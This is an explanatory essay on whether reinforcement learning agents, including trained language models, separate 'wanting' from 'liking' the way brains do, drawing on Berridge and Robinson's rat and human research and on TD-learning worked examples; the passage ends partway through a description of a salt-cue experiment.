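# Do reward-driven AI agents separate wanting from liking as brains do?

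## Wanting, liking and the parts of a reinforcement learning agent

People mostly want what they enjoy, but research since the late 1980s has found that wanting a reward and enjoying it depend on partly different brain systems, and one can change while the other stays the same. The clearest human cases come from addiction. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, reported interviews with 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. One drinker remembered good times until about the age of fifty, followed by a decade of "just drinking for nothing". Another respondent said using was "not even fun anymore" and more or less a chore, and wanted to get away from it.

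Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a number that engineers call reward. Such programs sometimes pursue things that are of no use to anyone. Whether this resembles the drinker's trouble depends on what wanting and liking are, and on whether the program has parts that could play the two roles.

The drinker is an extreme case, and most addiction looks different. Some of the people Kennett and colleagues interviewed still loved the drug but hated what came with it, and others said they had never got much pleasure from it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) see little evidence that liking for a drug usually declines as addiction develops. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who became addicted reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their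 liking for it stayed high and stable. So wanting usually grows out of proportion to liking, though a few people can end up wanting a drug they no longer like at all.

### Three components of reward

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have done the most to develop this account. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) splits what people loosely call "reward" into liking, wanting and learning.

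Liking is the hedonic impact of a reward, meaning the pleasure reaction when it arrives. Researchers infer it mainly from movements of the face and mouth. A sweet taste makes a newborn baby lick its lips and move its tongue rhythmically, and a bitter one makes it gape. Apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways.

Wanting, which Berridge and Robinson also call incentive salience, is the motivational pull that a reward exerts on behaviour. A stimulus that has come to predict the reward, called a cue, can exert the same pull. The cue then attracts attention, draws the person or animal toward it, and triggers effort to get the reward. Wanting tends to come in bursts. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke. They typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they have no prospect of a cigarette, but begin to crave one as landing approaches.

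Learning covers the associations and expectations formed by past experience, including which cue goes with which reward and which action leads to which outcome. Berridge and colleagues argue that wanting is also separable from learning, because predicting a reward is different from being drawn to its cue. Crack cocaine users sometimes "chase ghosts", scrabbling after white granules that they know are not cocaine. Animal experiments provide firmer evidence. Berridge and colleagues point to rats for which a lever sliding out of the wall signals food. Some rush to the lever and nibble it, while others go to the food tray, although the lever predicts the food equally well for all of them. Other experiments support the split between wanting and liking by showing that drugs and brain lesions can change how hard rats pursue food without changing their facial reactions to its taste.

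Berridge and Robinson write "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to give them a specific meaning. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) uses the quoted words for core processes that observers can detect in behaviour or physiology, whether or not the subject is conscious of them. Without quotation marks, the words refer to conscious feelings and, in the case of wanting, to ordinary goal-directed desire.

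A laboratory study of cocaine users shows why the difference is needed. The users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to produce any feeling they could report or any measurable effect on the heart and circulation. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had been sampling them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire for the thing chosen or conscious pleasure in it. But the dose may still have had a faint hedonic effect that the users could not report, and Berridge and colleagues had earlier cited very low doses of cocaine as a possible trigger of unconscious "liking". The study is therefore better evidence that people can choose something without being aware of their preference than that they can choose it without any pleasure.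 From here on, wanting and liking have their technical sense even without quotation marks.

Wanting in this sense also differs from a considered desire, which a person would state and defend on reflection. A considered desire rests on explicit memories and expectations. For example, a person might want a dentist appointment because they remember that the dentist helped last time. Wanting usually adds urgency to a plan the person already has, but it can also conflict with considered desire. Berridge and colleagues use the term "irrational wanting" for cases where someone is drawn to something they do not want on reflection.

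Kennett and colleagues make a related three-way division between wanting, liking and valuing, and use it to separate ordinary weakness of will from compulsion. Someone on a diet who eats chocolate wants it and likes it, but judges that they shouldn't eat it. The drinker above also judges that they shouldn't drink, but no longer likes it and only wants it.

Some philosophers reject this description of addiction. Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu hold that addictive desires are just strong appetites for pleasure, and that drug users deny the pleasure because society disapproves of it. Stigma surely affects some reports. Kennett and colleagues answer that their questions carried no such disapproval, and that many respondents talked freely about pleasure, which makes it odd to disbelieve those who said it had gone. They also argue against theorists who explain addiction as a choice of the greatest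 available reward. If "reward" means whatever a person chooses, the claim that addicts seek reward is true by definition and explains nothing.

### The agent, piece by piece

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the agent receives at each step and learns from. This definition does not involve pleasure, but it avoids this emptiness because an agent can fail to get reward, so the claim "this agent seeks reward" could be false.

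Suppose a small robot has to go down a hall and into a room with a charging dock. The agent is the program that controls the robot, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. The state, s, is whatever matters for the task at a given moment, here whether the robot is in the hall, in the dock room, or docked. The action, a, is what the agent does next, either moving forward or moving back. The designer sets the reward, r, to 1 when the robot docks and 0 at every other step.

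Whether a reward comes from the environment or from the agent itself depends partly on how one describes the system. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it both ways. In its standard mathematical model, the environment sends the reward signal, while in an earlier diagram the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. Learning works the same way in both cases.

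The agent's aim is to collect a large total over time. Engineers call that total the return, and usually discount it so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86 now, and after 17 steps about 0.84, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

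The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps behaving as it does. In practice the agent has only a learned estimate of this value. Agents can also estimate the value of taking a particular action in a state, written Q(s, a). The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is now usually a neural network, and it often gives each action a probability instead of picking one. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021) warns against confusing value with reward. The robot, for example, gets no reward for standing in the hall, but that state can have a high value because the dock is close.

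The agent improves its estimates by comparing each one with what it finds a step later. The most common form of this method, temporal difference learning, uses the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the state that follows s. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error: the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves in response.

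Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the current estimates are 0.5 for the hall and 0.8 for the dock room. The robot moves from the hall into the dock room and receives no reward. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5, which is 0.22. The new estimate for the hall is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22, or 0.522. The estimate rose although the robot received no reward, because it reached a place that looked better than expected. Updates like this spread value backward from a reward to the states that lead to it. With γ set to 0, the formula reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists had already used to describe conditioning in animals. A leading theory holds that bursts of dopamine in the brain carry the same kind of prediction error signal.

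After many trips the estimates settle at 1 for the dock room and 0.9 for the hall. Docking still brings a reward of 1, but the prediction error is now 1 + 0 − 1, which is zero. So even this simple agent has several quantities that could be mistaken for a single measure of "how good things are". On a familiar route, the value is high before the reward arrives at the end, and the prediction error stays at zero throughout.

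Reward and value can also differ. If someone cuts the power to the dock and the reward for docking drops to 0, the value of the hall remains 0.9 at first, and the robot sets off as readily as before. If it keeps going back, the estimate for the dock room takes 22 unrewarded visits at this learning rate to fall below 0.1. Until then, the robot is pursuing something that no longer rewards it. Its case differs from the drinker's because its estimate is merely out of date and each visit corrects it, whereas ten years of joyless drinking ought to have corrected any estimate that could be corrected. A persuasive counterpart to wanting without liking would have to persist even after many unrewarded visits.

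Many agents divide the work between an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic learns the values. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic as sending the prediction error to the actor, which uses it to improve. In the example, the error of 0.22 would make the actor somewhat more likely to choose "forward" the next time the robot is in the hall. A negative error would make it less likely to do so.

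The division between actor and critic is a design choice. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, has no separate actor. The agent estimates the value of each action and, apart from some random exploration, takes the one with the highest estimate. When engineers use both an actor and a critic, they may build them as two networks or as one network with two outputs. Because the number of separable parts varies from system to system, any general statement about which parts reinforcement learning agents have is suspect.

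### Adding a reward from inside

The update has a serious practical weakness when rewards are rare. Suppose that all estimates start at zero and the dock lies at the end of a long maze. Until the robot first stumbles on the dock, all rewards and estimates are 0, so every prediction error is also 0 and the robot learns nothing. If reaching the dock takes twenty correct left-or-right choices in a row, a robot that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts.

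Designers often respond by paying the agent for something it can find everywhere, such as novelty:

r_total = r_task + βr_intrinsic

Here r_task is the reward for the job, r_intrinsic is the added reward, and β is the weight on the added reward. If entering an unfamiliar room earns an intrinsic reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the robot receives 0.1 at a step where it used to receive nothing. The prediction error is no longer zero, so learning can begin long before the robot has seen the dock.

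Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic when the agent computes it only from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. Belikov notes that existing methods are highly effective when rewards are dense, meaning frequent enough to guide each stage of learning. Part of the appeal of intrinsic rewards is the analogy with biology. Organisms in nature are not given a reward function, so evolution must have produced some kind of built-in preferences instead. Researchers have tried adding many kinds of intrinsic reward, most of them some form of curiosity.

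The formula adds the two terms together, and in the simplest arrangement the critic receives only the total. A room that leads to the dock and a room that is strange can therefore end up with the same value, which doesn't show where it came from. The designer included novelty only as a means of finding the dock, but the agent learns from the sum and has no information about that purpose.

### Language models

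Developers also use reinforcement learning on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the same vocabulary applies easily. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the state as the user's prompt plus the text produced so far, and an action as the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model itself is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. It can already do this before reinforcement learning starts, because developers first train it to predict text. They then have it write responses, which they score, commonly with a separate reward model or, where one exists, a program that checks the answer. They use the scores to adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

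According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), methods that train the policy directly, with or without a critic, dominate current practice. ReMax, an early method without a critic, has the model generate one extra response by picking the most likely token at each step, then uses that response's score as the baseline for judging the others. A language model trained this way has a policy and received rewards during training, but it never had a separate learned estimate of value.

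The reward is normally gone by the time anyone uses the model. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* points out that an agent needs only its policy to control its behaviour once learning has finished. When a person chats with a deployed model, the model produces tokens from fixed weights. Ordinarily no reward model scores the reply as it appears, and no prediction error changes the weights, although some developers continue to train their systems on feedback from use. The drinker's brain, by contrast, reacts to each glass and goes on learning from it. Anyone comparing such a model with a brain therefore has to specify whether they mean the model in training or the model in use.

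### Function and feeling

People often confuse two questions about whether machines can want without liking. The functional question is whether the agent has one signal that drives pursuit and another that registers how good an outcome is when it arrives, so that either can change without the other. The question about feeling is whether the agent experiences anything when it is drawn to a reward or gets one.

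The question about function is the main subject here. It is the easier of the two to study because engineers can read the numbers inside an artificial agent, change one and see how the rest change. No one has that kind of access to the brain of a rat or a person.

Neuroscientists also routinely distinguish a feeling from an observable reaction, even when they disagree about what emotion is. Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that verbal report is the best evidence for one. On his view, a rat that licks its lips at sugar is reacting, and calling the reaction an emotion assumes too much. Berridge replies that emotional processes can occur without feeling, and that it is a double standard to demand certainty about the inner life of animals when nobody has it about other people. Both accept the distinction, and the finding that a rat's pursuit of sugar and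 its facial response to sugar can change independently doesn't depend on which of them is right about what the rat feels.

The separation between wanting and liking is a more pressing issue with language models because they can talk. In 2018, before the current systems existed, Berridge predicted that programs might soon talk about enjoying sunsets so convincingly that listeners would credit them with emotion. Decades earlier, people had confided their troubles to ELIZA, a simple program that gave scripted replies like a psychotherapist's. Such talk doesn't prove that the speaker has the feelings it describes, and Berridge thinks it is an unreliable guide even in humans, who often construct explanations of their reactions after the fact.

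Berridge's case for animals also doesn't transfer easily to machines. It relies on rats and people sharing much of the relevant brain circuitry by descent, so that what researchers learn about liking in one bears on the other. A reinforcement learning agent has no such ancestry. If researchers found two cleanly separable signals in an agent, they would learn that wanting and liking are separate functions in it, but not whether it feels anything.

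## The evidence that brains separate wanting from liking

Most tests of how much an animal likes a food actually measure how much it wants the food. Researchers can weigh what a rat eats, offer it a choice, or count how often it presses a lever, but in each case the rat has to go after the food. They therefore couldn't tell from these measures if wanting had changed while liking stayed the same. The case for two systems depends on a measure of liking that doesn't require the animal to pursue food, which for rats is the taste reactivity test.

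### The taste reactivity test

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, describe the procedure for measuring liking in rats. The experimenter implants a thin tube that opens inside the rat's mouth, pumps in 1 ml of solution over a minute, and films the rat's face in a mirror under a transparent floor. Scorers then watch the film in slow motion and count tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as disliking. The rat doesn't have to do anything to receive the solution, so the test works even on an animal that never approaches food.

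The scorers count movements, so treating those movements as signs of liking needs a justification. Roy Wise, who developed and later withdrew the theory that dopamine produces pleasure, objected that the test only records whether a rat accepts or rejects food, which ordinary measures of eating already do. But eating and facial reactions can change separately. A full rat refuses further food and makes fewer liking reactions, yet it doesn't start gaping, even after swallowing a tenth of its body weight in a rich solution. Bombesin, a chemical that probably helps to end meals, makes rats drink less sugar without changing their facial reactions to it.

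The reactions could also be mere reflexes, which is harder to rule out. A rat still licks at sugar and gapes at bitter quinine after surgeons cut the connections between its brainstem and forebrain, so a normal reaction doesn't prove that the forebrain is evaluating the taste. But such a rat can't change its reactions through experience. If an intact rat gets sick after tasting something sweet, it later gapes at that taste, whereas a rat with the cut connections keeps licking. Researchers can use this difference to check whether the forebrain still controls the reactions.

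The facial-reaction test measures liking only for tastes. A rat's face doesn't show how much it likes an injection of cocaine, so claims about liking for drugs are based mainly on what people report.

### Rats without dopamine

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. They had good reason to, because drugs that block dopamine receptors make animals work less for food, and a rat that has lost most of its dopamine will starve beside a full dish. Berridge expected these drugs to suppress liking reactions too, but they didn't. Parker and colleagues did report that one such drug gradually made rats dislike a sweet taste that lasted several minutes, but a later collaborative study failed to replicate the crucial evidence.

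An earlier experiment with brain lesions had also left liking intact, but it destroyed only about 85% of the dopamine in one region, and the remainder might have been enough to sustain liking. In 1998 Berridge and Robinson tried to remove nearly all of it. They injected 28 rats with 6-OHDA, a poison that kills dopamine neurons, and gave ten others the same fluid without the poison. They targeted the fibres that supply the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, two regions deep in the forebrain that receive much of the brain's dopamine. Rats that stopped eating were fed condensed milk and water through a stomach tube. The main analysis covered only the 12 rats that ate nothing on their own for all 17 days, because the experimenters wanted to know whether liking survives once wanting has gone.

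These rats made as many liking reactions to sugar as the healthy ones, and made more of them to a strong solution than to a weak one. They gaped at quinine as often as the healthy rats did. These results also count against the idea that they had stopped eating because they could no longer move their mouths properly.

The second experiment tested whether the rats' reactions were only reflexes. Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the lesioned rats a new sweet drink three times, and made them ill with an injection after each drink. The rats went from licking to gaping at the taste, just as healthy rats did. So the forebrain still controlled their facial reactions, and they could still learn to dislike a taste they had liked. In the third experiment, the tranquillizer diazepam, which makes food taste better to normal rats, also increased liking reactions in the lesioned rats.

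The claim that liking needs no dopamine at all in the neostriatum and accumbens rests on three rats. When Berridge and Robinson examined the brains, the 12 rats had lost on average 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the accumbens, and only three had lost more than 99% in both. Those three behaved much like the others, except that one made as many liking reactions after the illness as before, although it also gaped more. Diazepam roughly tripled the three rats' liking reactions, from 4.7 to 14.3 on average, but with so few animals the increase was not statistically significant. The more general result, that rats can lose all interest in food and still react normally to sweetness, is secure.

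### Animals with extra dopamine

Researchers have also tested the effects of raising dopamine, as Susana Peciña and colleagues did with mutant mice. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that, across this and related work, animals with more dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet rewards and eat more, but their liking reactions do not reliably change. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated rats' lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps control feeding. The rats ate avidly while the current was on, but made no more liking reactions than usual, and if anything reacted to the food with more distaste.

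John Salamone and colleagues interpret dopamine's role differently. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, they found that changing an animal's dopamine does not alter which food it prefers when all the food is available without work. Dopamine does affect the choice when the better food takes work to get, because an animal with more dopamine will work harder for it. On this reading, dopamine makes animals less sensitive to effort and does not make rewards more attractive.

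The effort account is a serious rival to incentive salience, but both link dopamine to pursuing rewards rather than enjoying them. The rats that nibble a lever because it signals food are some evidence for incentive salience in particular. Approaching a signal in this way depends on dopamine, and the food arrives whether or not the rat touches the lever. Lower sensitivity to effort might explain why a rat does more of the work that a reward requires, but not why it does work that gains it nothing.

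### Where the brain amplifies liking

If dopamine doesn't produce liking, something else must. Peciña and Berridge injected tiny amounts of a drug that acts like the brain's own opioids at many points in the medial shell, a part of the rat's nucleus accumbens. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that the drug tripled liking reactions to sugar in one quadrant of the shell, about a cubic millimetre in volume. Researchers call such a place a hedonic hotspot. In a "coldspot" of similar size further back, the same drug reduced liking reactions, and everywhere else in the shell it left them unchanged. But injections at every site, including the coldspot, made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual.

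Other laboratories and methods have since extended the map. In 2026, *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* reported another hotspot in a neighbouring region, where the same drug raised liking reactions to 173% of their normal level. In a coldspot beside it, the drug lowered these reactions to 61% of normal.

Hotspots can amplify liking, but ordinary liking may not need them. Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, used a cannabis-like chemical found naturally in the brain to increase liking in the accumbens hotspot. An opioid blocker cancelled the increase but, when given alone, did not change reactions to sugar. Damage to the ventral pallidum, a region connected to the accumbens, does abolish liking, and rats with lesions there react to sweet food with disgust. Berridge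 and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, conclude that wanting depends on large, robust systems and liking on smaller, more fragile ones.

### Wanting what hurts

In the studies described so far, the animals wanted food more than they liked it, but the food was still pleasant. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) got rats to pursue something painful. They used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to neurons in the central amygdala, a small region that helps give rewards and threats their importance. A laser could then make those neurons fire. Control rats received a virus without the working protein.

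The experimenters put each rat in a box with a metal rod that gave a mild shock when touched. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched it once or twice, then kept away, and many kicked bedding over it, a defence rats use against threats. The stimulated rats averaged five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched each time but went back within seconds or minutes, and about two-thirds chewed the rod. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, all five rats in that test repeatedly climbed over it to reach the rod.

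In other rats, Warlow and colleagues paired the same kind of laser stimulation with one of two rewards, sugar or cocaine. The rats chose the paired reward 87% of the time, whichever it was, while control rats chose the two about equally. The stimulation therefore seems to draw rats strongly to whatever it accompanies.

One simpler explanation is that the rats enjoyed the laser and put up with the shocks to get it. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment partly to examine this. Their stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, against fewer than two for controls, but showed no special interest in a dummy rod that brought the laser without the shock. When the rats could switch on the laser by itself, some did so hundreds of times and others never did, yet those that never did went to the shock rod almost as often as the rest. Any rat could also have had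 the laser without pain by sitting near the shock rod and not touching it, but none did.

The rats' flinches suggest that the stimulation didn't numb the pain. In the earlier study, the same stimulation also made rats more fearful when the shock came through the floor and they couldn't control it. Some numbing is still possible, since the amygdala can alter pain.

Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have wanted the rod, which had become attractive, and not the shocks themselves. That would still be wanting without liking, but "what hurts" in the title would then refer to the rod rather than the shocks. They also found that stimulating only the amygdala neurons that carry D1 dopamine receptors was enough to produce the effect, while stimulating two other types of neuron did not produce it.

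### Evidence from people

People can rate how much they want and like something, but these conscious ratings are only a rough guide to the underlying processes. In their thirty-year review, Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which reducing dopamine lowered people's wanting for a reward but not their liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, rate the pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic.

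Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine, and many people enjoy them, but the dopamine may not cause the enjoyment, because these drugs also have other effects in the brain. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reviews studies in which blocking dopamine reduced how much more cocaine people wanted but not how pleasurable they rated it. If the extra dopamine caused the pleasure, blocking it should have lowered those ratings too.

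Treatment for Parkinson's disease is close to an experiment in raising dopamine. Untreated patients are less prone than other people to drug abuse and behavioural addictions. Up to 45% of patients on medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, which in some become compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex. Others crave L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Their craving can grow stronger just after a dose, so a wish to relieve withdrawal doesn't explain it. These patients do not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In one imaging study, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

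Two studies from 2026 are consistent with the split but are weaker evidence for it, because neither changed anything in the brain. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, depressed patients gave lower ratings than other people for wanting food when they first saw pictures of it, but not for liking it. Liking ratings at that stage are predictions, so the later ratings, made with the food in front of them, are the relevant ones for liking itself. In the brain-scanning study *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, the nucleus accumbens responded most clearly to cues for food that people went on to accept, and part of the prefrontal cortex responded when juice arrived. The researchers warn that they took no ratings of pleasure, so the second response may or may not reflect liking.

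### Incentive sensitization

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed a theory of addiction that combined the work on dopamine and wanting with a finding about drugs. With repeated use, some of a drug's effects weaken (tolerance) but others grow (sensitization). Repeated, intermittent use can make the dopamine system release more dopamine in response to the drug. If dopamine produces wanting, addicts should then want the drug more without enjoying it more. Nobody thinks they enjoy it more and more and are content with less of it, as they should if dopamine produced pleasure.

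According to the theory, a sensitized system overreacts when the person meets something that has accompanied the drug, or vividly imagines taking it, but it isn't overactive all the time. The extra wanting concentrates on the drug because it attaches to cues that were present during past use. Stress, excitement or withdrawal can strengthen it. Someone who has stopped using the drug may therefore cope for weeks, then see an old dealer or a familiar pipe and feel an urge that nothing in those weeks had prepared them for. They may have to resist many such urges, and giving in once can start a binge.

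Withdrawal fades in days or weeks, but sensitization has persisted for months to years after drug use stopped, in both rats and people. This is the theory's main advantage over the older view that addicts take drugs to escape withdrawal, because it can explain why many people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

Tolerance to cocaine can hide sensitization for a while. Rats with access to cocaine for six hours a day seemed to lose their sensitization, which led some critics to argue that it matters only early on. But in later experiments, such rats were sensitized when tested 30 days after the cocaine stopped. Rats that take cocaine in binges with pauses, as most human users do, show the strongest sensitization.

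The human brain scans are harder to interpret. Some show a weaker dopamine response in addicted people, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitization appears only in settings that the person connects with the drug, and a hospital scanner isn't one. Some evidence supports this, since cocaine users who prepared the drug with their usual equipment in the laboratory had a heightened dopamine response, and users without the equipment did not. But researchers could explain many negative results this way, so the reply would be more convincing if they predicted in advance which settings would produce which response.

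Researchers also dispute whether the incentive-sensitization theory explains opioid addiction. Some argue that people can become addicted to heroin without much involvement of the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer that the theory does apply, because opioids release dopamine indirectly and heroin cues activate the same circuits in users as cues for other drugs. The amount of dopamine may vary widely between opioids, however.

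The theory isn't meant to explain all drug use. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many heavy users in their twenties later stop on their own. Robinson and Berridge suspect that most of those who stop never became strongly sensitized. They conclude in their review that three decades of evidence have strengthened the theory, and most of the field has moved toward their view of dopamine's role in wanting. But they are assessing their own theory, and much of the work on facial reactions, hotspots and the shock rod comes from Berridge's laboratory or people who trained there.

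### How separate are the two systems?

Wanting and liking mostly go together in ordinary life. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* (2026) points out that people and animals are motivated partly by how pleasant they expect something to be, which they learn from having liked it before. The brain circuits for wanting and liking also overlap. Opioids in the accumbens affect both, as the hotspot experiments show.

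*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* (2025) goes further, arguing that wanting normally works by changing the value of a reward, and that exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, including by addictive drugs. This is a fair point about how common the split is, but it isn't an argument against two mechanisms. If wanting and liking normally match, researchers have to interfere with one mechanism to discover that there are two. The point does limit how far the split can explain everyday choices, which people make without anything being injected into the accumbens.

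The psychologist Amitai Shenhav rejects the division more fundamentally. Most theories hold that the brain computes a value for each option and that feelings influence this value, result from it, or compete with it. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav proposes that feeling is the only value there is. In his account, every situation a person can bring to mind, whether past, present or imagined, comes with some feeling, from slight unease to delight. The more vivid the situation, the stronger the feeling. Together these feelings form a landscape, and people act to move toward the parts they expect to feel better. For example, someone writing a grant application keeps going because submitting it would feel good and missing the deadline would feel bad. The same person opens an email because not knowing what it says is slightly unpleasant.

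Shenhav's idea that feelings drive everything explains a good deal. It can even explain why cues trigger craving, since a cue makes the drug more vivid. But it fits some results badly. In an experiment Berridge describes, thirsty people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces they poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, than after neutral ones. After angry faces they did the reverse. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. Shenhav could answer that the feelings were too faint to report, but that would make it difficult to test whether feelings drive everything.

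The shock rod is a bigger problem for Shenhav's theory. The theory is mainly about people, but a supporter could extend it to rats by supposing that the stimulation makes them expect, each time, that the rod will feel good. That expectation would have to persist through about forty shocks in three days. The theory would then have to allow an expected feeling to drive action even if it permanently differs from the feeling that follows, which amounts to separating wanting from liking.

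### More than a gap between expectation and outcome

In neuroscience, a double dissociation means that one intervention changes A but not B, and another changes B but not A. It is well established that changing dopamine alters pursuit but not liking. The evidence for the reverse is less clear, because most things that increase liking also make animals eat more. The best evidence comes from rats without dopamine, which had eaten nothing for weeks. Illness lowered their liking and diazepam raised it, but their appetite couldn't fall any further, and nobody checked whether diazepam revived it. The opioid coldspot helps fill this gap, because one drug there makes rats like sugar less but eat more, which couldn't happen if a single quantity governed both.

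These results are stronger evidence of two systems than a difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Any system that learns from experience will show that difference until it corrects its estimates, as the robot with the unpowered dock did.

Wanting doesn't behave like a learned estimate of expected reward. A cue that brings food half the time attracts rats more strongly than one that always brings it, even though the first cue's expected reward is half as large. In recordings from salt-deprived rats and rats on amphetamine, a cue's pull also changes before the animal has had a chance to learn anything new. Mathematical models of wanting are meant to account for these recordings.

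The shock rod is the plainest case. On the fourth day, Nguyen and Berridge left the laser off. The rats had been taking about 14 shocks a session, but this time they took two or three and then mostly kept away, so they evidently knew by then that the rod hurt. On the fifth day the laser was on again, and the rats returned to the rod and took about 11 shocks.

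## Mathematical models of wanting

A reinforcement learning agent's value estimates resemble wanting, because they are high for places that lead to reward and the agent tends to go to those places. The simplest mathematical model of wanting in animals also treats it as a stored estimate of future reward. This model explains much of what dopamine does, but it fails when an animal's needs suddenly change. Later models try to account for such changes.

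### Wanting as a stored value

The stored-value model starts from recordings of dopamine neurons. These neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once the animal has learned that a tone predicts the reward, the neurons fire at the tone, and the reward no longer changes their firing rate. If the reward fails to arrive, their firing drops below normal.

The prediction error in temporal difference learning follows the same pattern. Suppose that during training a tone sounds at unpredictable moments, a reward of 1 always follows, and there is no discounting. Afterward, the tone has a value of 1 and the silence before it a value of about 0. When the tone sounds, the error is 0 + 1 − 0, or 1. When the reward arrives, the error is 0, as it was for the trained robot at its dock. If no reward comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1, or −1.

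McClure, Daw and Montague (2003) proposed in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* that wanting is the expected future reward that an animal learns from errors in its reward predictions. In their model, dopamine corrects the stored values and makes the animal favor actions that seem likely to turn out better than expected.

They applied the model to an experiment in which Satoshi Ikemoto and Jaak Panksepp trained rats to run down an alley to a bottle of sugar solution. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine, the rats ran much more slowly, but they drank as much as usual once someone put them at the bottle. McClure and colleagues simulated the alley as five positions with a reward of 1 at the end. The simulated rat considers a move, computes the prediction error δ that the move would bring, and makes the move with probability

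P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

where m is a scaling constant and b is the strength of the dopamine block. If m is 1, the rat accepts a move with δ = 0 half the time when b is 0, but only 27% of the time when b is 1. It therefore takes longer to reach the sugar, as the real rats did.

The model also explains a slower effect. Rats on low doses of pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, at first ran for food as fast as ever. They slowed during a second day of testing a week later, much like rats whose runs no longer ended in food. In the model, the block also lowers every correction to the stored values. A fully trained rat has a prediction error of 0 when it reaches the food, so a block of 0.2 makes the correction negative even though the food is there. As the stored value shrinks over repeated trips, the rat loses interest.

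If wanting is a stored value, however, it can change only through new experience. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone comes before a disgusting mouthful of salt, and the tone has a stored value of −1.3. The rat then becomes short of salt, so the same mouthful would now be worth +1.3. The rat hasn't tasted salt in this condition and has had no prediction error to learn from, so the tone keeps its value of −1.3 and the rat should still shrink from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rat would have to taste the salt after the tone seven times before the stored value rose above zero. If the experimenter plays the tone without salt, the value will drift toward 0 but never become positive.

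### A cue for salt

Salt is good for testing this prediction. Laboratory food contains plenty of it, so an ordinary laboratory rat has never been short of salt and cannot have learned what salt is worth when it is. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) describe such a test from their laboratory in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. The experimenters squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into rats' mouths after one tone, a sugar solution after another, and nothing after a third. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which passes on much of the output of the brain's wanting circuits. During training, these neurons fired strongly only to the sugar tone.

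The experimenters then gave the rats injections that produced a salt deficiency overnight, and played the tones again without any salt or sugar. The neurons now fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. Their responses to the sugar tone and the meaningless tone did not increase.

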